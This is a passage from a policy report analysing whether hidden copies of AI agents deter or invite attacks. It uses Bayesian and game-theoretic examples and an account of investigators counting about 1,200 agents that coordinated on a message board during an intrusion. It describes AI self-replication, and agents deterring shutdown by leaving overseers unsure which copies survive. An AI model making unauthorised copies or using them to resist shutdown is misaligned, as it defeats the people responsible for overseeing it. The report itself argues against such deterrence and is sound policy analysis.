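Hidden copies of an AI agent are plausible because copying is easy, but a particular owner's claim to have them is hard to believe because the owner could make it whether or not it was true. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an owner has hidden copies. It expects that an owner with hidden copies would always claim to have them, and that an owner without any would make the same claim 80 per cent of the time, since bluffing carries no penalty. Hearing the claim should then raise the attacker's estimate only to about 12 per cent.

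China can display its missiles in a test or a parade, but an AI has no good way to display its copies. A hidden copy that reveals itself shows only that one copy exists, and the attacker can then try to shut it down. Outsiders can't count copies by counting replies, because one program can answer under many names. Keeping the copies secret doesn't deter an attacker either if the attacker doesn't suspect they exist, just as the unsuspected Soviet tactical warheads in Cuba did not deter the United States.

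A true claim to have no hidden copies is just as hard to prove. Suppose the attacker again starts with a 10 per cent estimate that the owner has hidden copies, and expects all owners without them to deny having them, along with nine in ten of those that do. A denial lowers the estimate to about 9 per cent. If investigators then search and find nothing, and they had an even chance of finding copies that were there, the estimate falls to about 5 per cent. It can't reach zero, because a file of weights could still be somewhere nobody has searched. Iraq had the same difficulty before 2003 in proving that it had no weapons of mass destruction.

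Copies are much easier to count when whoever runs the computers keeps records of every agent from the start. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the test and had kept transcripts of each one's actions and reasoning. Many of the agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and tried to establish, among other things, how many agents had taken part.

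Their first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion. They picked messages at random and mostly failed to find who had written them, so they concluded that the set was missing most of the relevant agents. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a bigger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. It then searched the transcripts for the name of the message board and found it in 1,196 of them.

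To check the larger set, the investigators took another 100 messages at random. They traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them, and believed they had identified the agent behind another six. If 5 per cent of all messages had come from agents outside the set, the chance of finding at most one such message in the sample would have been about 4 per cent. This supports Wijk and colleagues' conclusion that the agents in the set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity.

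The figure of roughly 1,200 agents is therefore reliable, but it covers only those that used one message board, and some agents had also communicated elsewhere. Investigators with privileged access at first missed more than two-thirds of the activity, and they learned this only because they could compare the messages with the transcripts. An outside attacker would have neither the messages nor the transcripts, so it might easily make a similar mistake about how many copies it had found and never discover it.

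The company that runs an AI can know almost exactly how many copies exist, while everyone else has almost no idea. If the company publishes the weights, it loses that knowledge too. Alibaba cannot count all the copies of Qwen, because anyone can download the model and run it. As long as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights secure, copies of their models should run only on computers whose operators can keep records.

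### Why hidden copies could invite an attack

As with hidden data centres, doubt about how many copies would survive may make an attack riskier but also make it seem more necessary. Min writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and METR have all named self-replication as a danger sign, because people might struggle to control a system that spreads. If a developer learned that its agent had unauthorised copies, it would have a strong reason to shut all of them down at once. A rival might strike for the same reason, and other governments might help it.

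Suppose an agent does useful work for many people, including the rival. Disabling it would deprive the rival of services worth 5, so G is −5. The rival expects harm of only 2 from leaving it alone, so G + W is −3, and the rival has no reason to attack even though the agent can't retaliate. If the rival then comes to suspect hidden copies, p rises to 10 per cent. With L, the damage from retaliation, at 100, the expected loss from retaliation rises from zero to 10. But W also rises, from 2 to 20, because the rival fears a system that may be spreading in secret. G + W is now 15, which is more than 10, so the rival has a reason to attack that it didn't have when the agent had no deterrent.

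Hidden copies work better against a rival that is greedy but not afraid. If G is 5 and W is 2, that rival will attack an agent that can't retaliate. Suspected copies that raise p to 10 per cent and W only to 4 would deter it, since 9 is less than 10. But an agent's owner may not know which kind of rival it faces, and both kinds hear the same rumour.

The fear also puts the rival under time pressure. If it thinks it could cope with 50 surviving copies but not 100, and that the number might double in a month, it has a month to act. Even a false rumour would have this effect, because the rival can't wait to find out whether it is true. The supply of plutonium limits how quickly a nuclear arsenal can grow, but the limit on copies is the supply of computers, and a frightened rival might not know how many of those were available.

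*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Lewis Hammond and colleagues, 2025) includes information asymmetries and commitment problems among the factors that can turn dealings between AI systems into conflict. Two sides may fail to reach a bargain that would suit both if one can't check the other's strength or trust its promises about the future. This report infers that secret copies cause both problems, since a rival can't tell how many there are and couldn't verify a promise to delete them.

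In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein describe a conflict between humans and powerful AI systems with different goals. They model it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, although both would prefer peace. They propose giving AI systems basic legal rights, such as the right to make contracts and hold property. Both sides would then gain from trade and would lose those gains by attacking.

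In the decision rule, trade lowers G without anyone hiding anything. Hidden copies could even hinder trade, because a court would need to know which copies a contract bound, and a trading partner would want to know that another copy could not break the agreement while the first one kept it. Salib and Goldstein's proposal is controversial because AI systems with property and legal standing might become harder to control. But their argument is a reason to think that making an attack unprofitable protects the target better than making it hard to find.

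### Making copies countable

The case for countable copies is strongest when an agent's own developer is best placed to disable it. People need to be able to shut down an AI system that behaves dangerously. A system that could deter them by leaving them unsure what would survive would have defeated one of their main safeguards. This kind of deterrence may be acceptable between two governments that have to live with each other, but there is no similar case for using it against the people responsible for overseeing an AI system.

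The choice is harder between rivals because accurate records also help an attacker. As with missiles, an attacker that knows the total can tell when it has found every copy, and the records that show how many copies exist usually show where they run. A company might therefore let outside investigators examine its records and publish only the result. The investigation at OpenAI partly followed this approach. OpenAI withheld some figures about the scale of its test, but the investigators could still explain how they counted the agents and how complete they thought the count was. A rival government would need much more assurance, including evidence that the company had no other computers.

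Counting also does nothing to protect an agent from a rival that wants to destroy it and isn't afraid of it. To guard against such a rival, the owner could openly keep a few backup copies of the weights in secure storage and let independent inspectors confirm that they exist and that nobody is running them. The rival would then know that an attack could only interrupt the agent's work. It would also have less to fear from these backups than from hidden running copies, because a stored file can do nothing until someone loads it onto a computer. The number of backups could be public while their locations stayed secret, as in the MX plan.

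Each backup could also be stolen, and a thief could run unrecorded copies. Two or three well-guarded backups would therefore probably be better than twenty. Keeping backups would give a rival less reason to destroy the agent, but it would not protect the computers the agent runs on, so a rival that wanted only a few months' delay might still attack.
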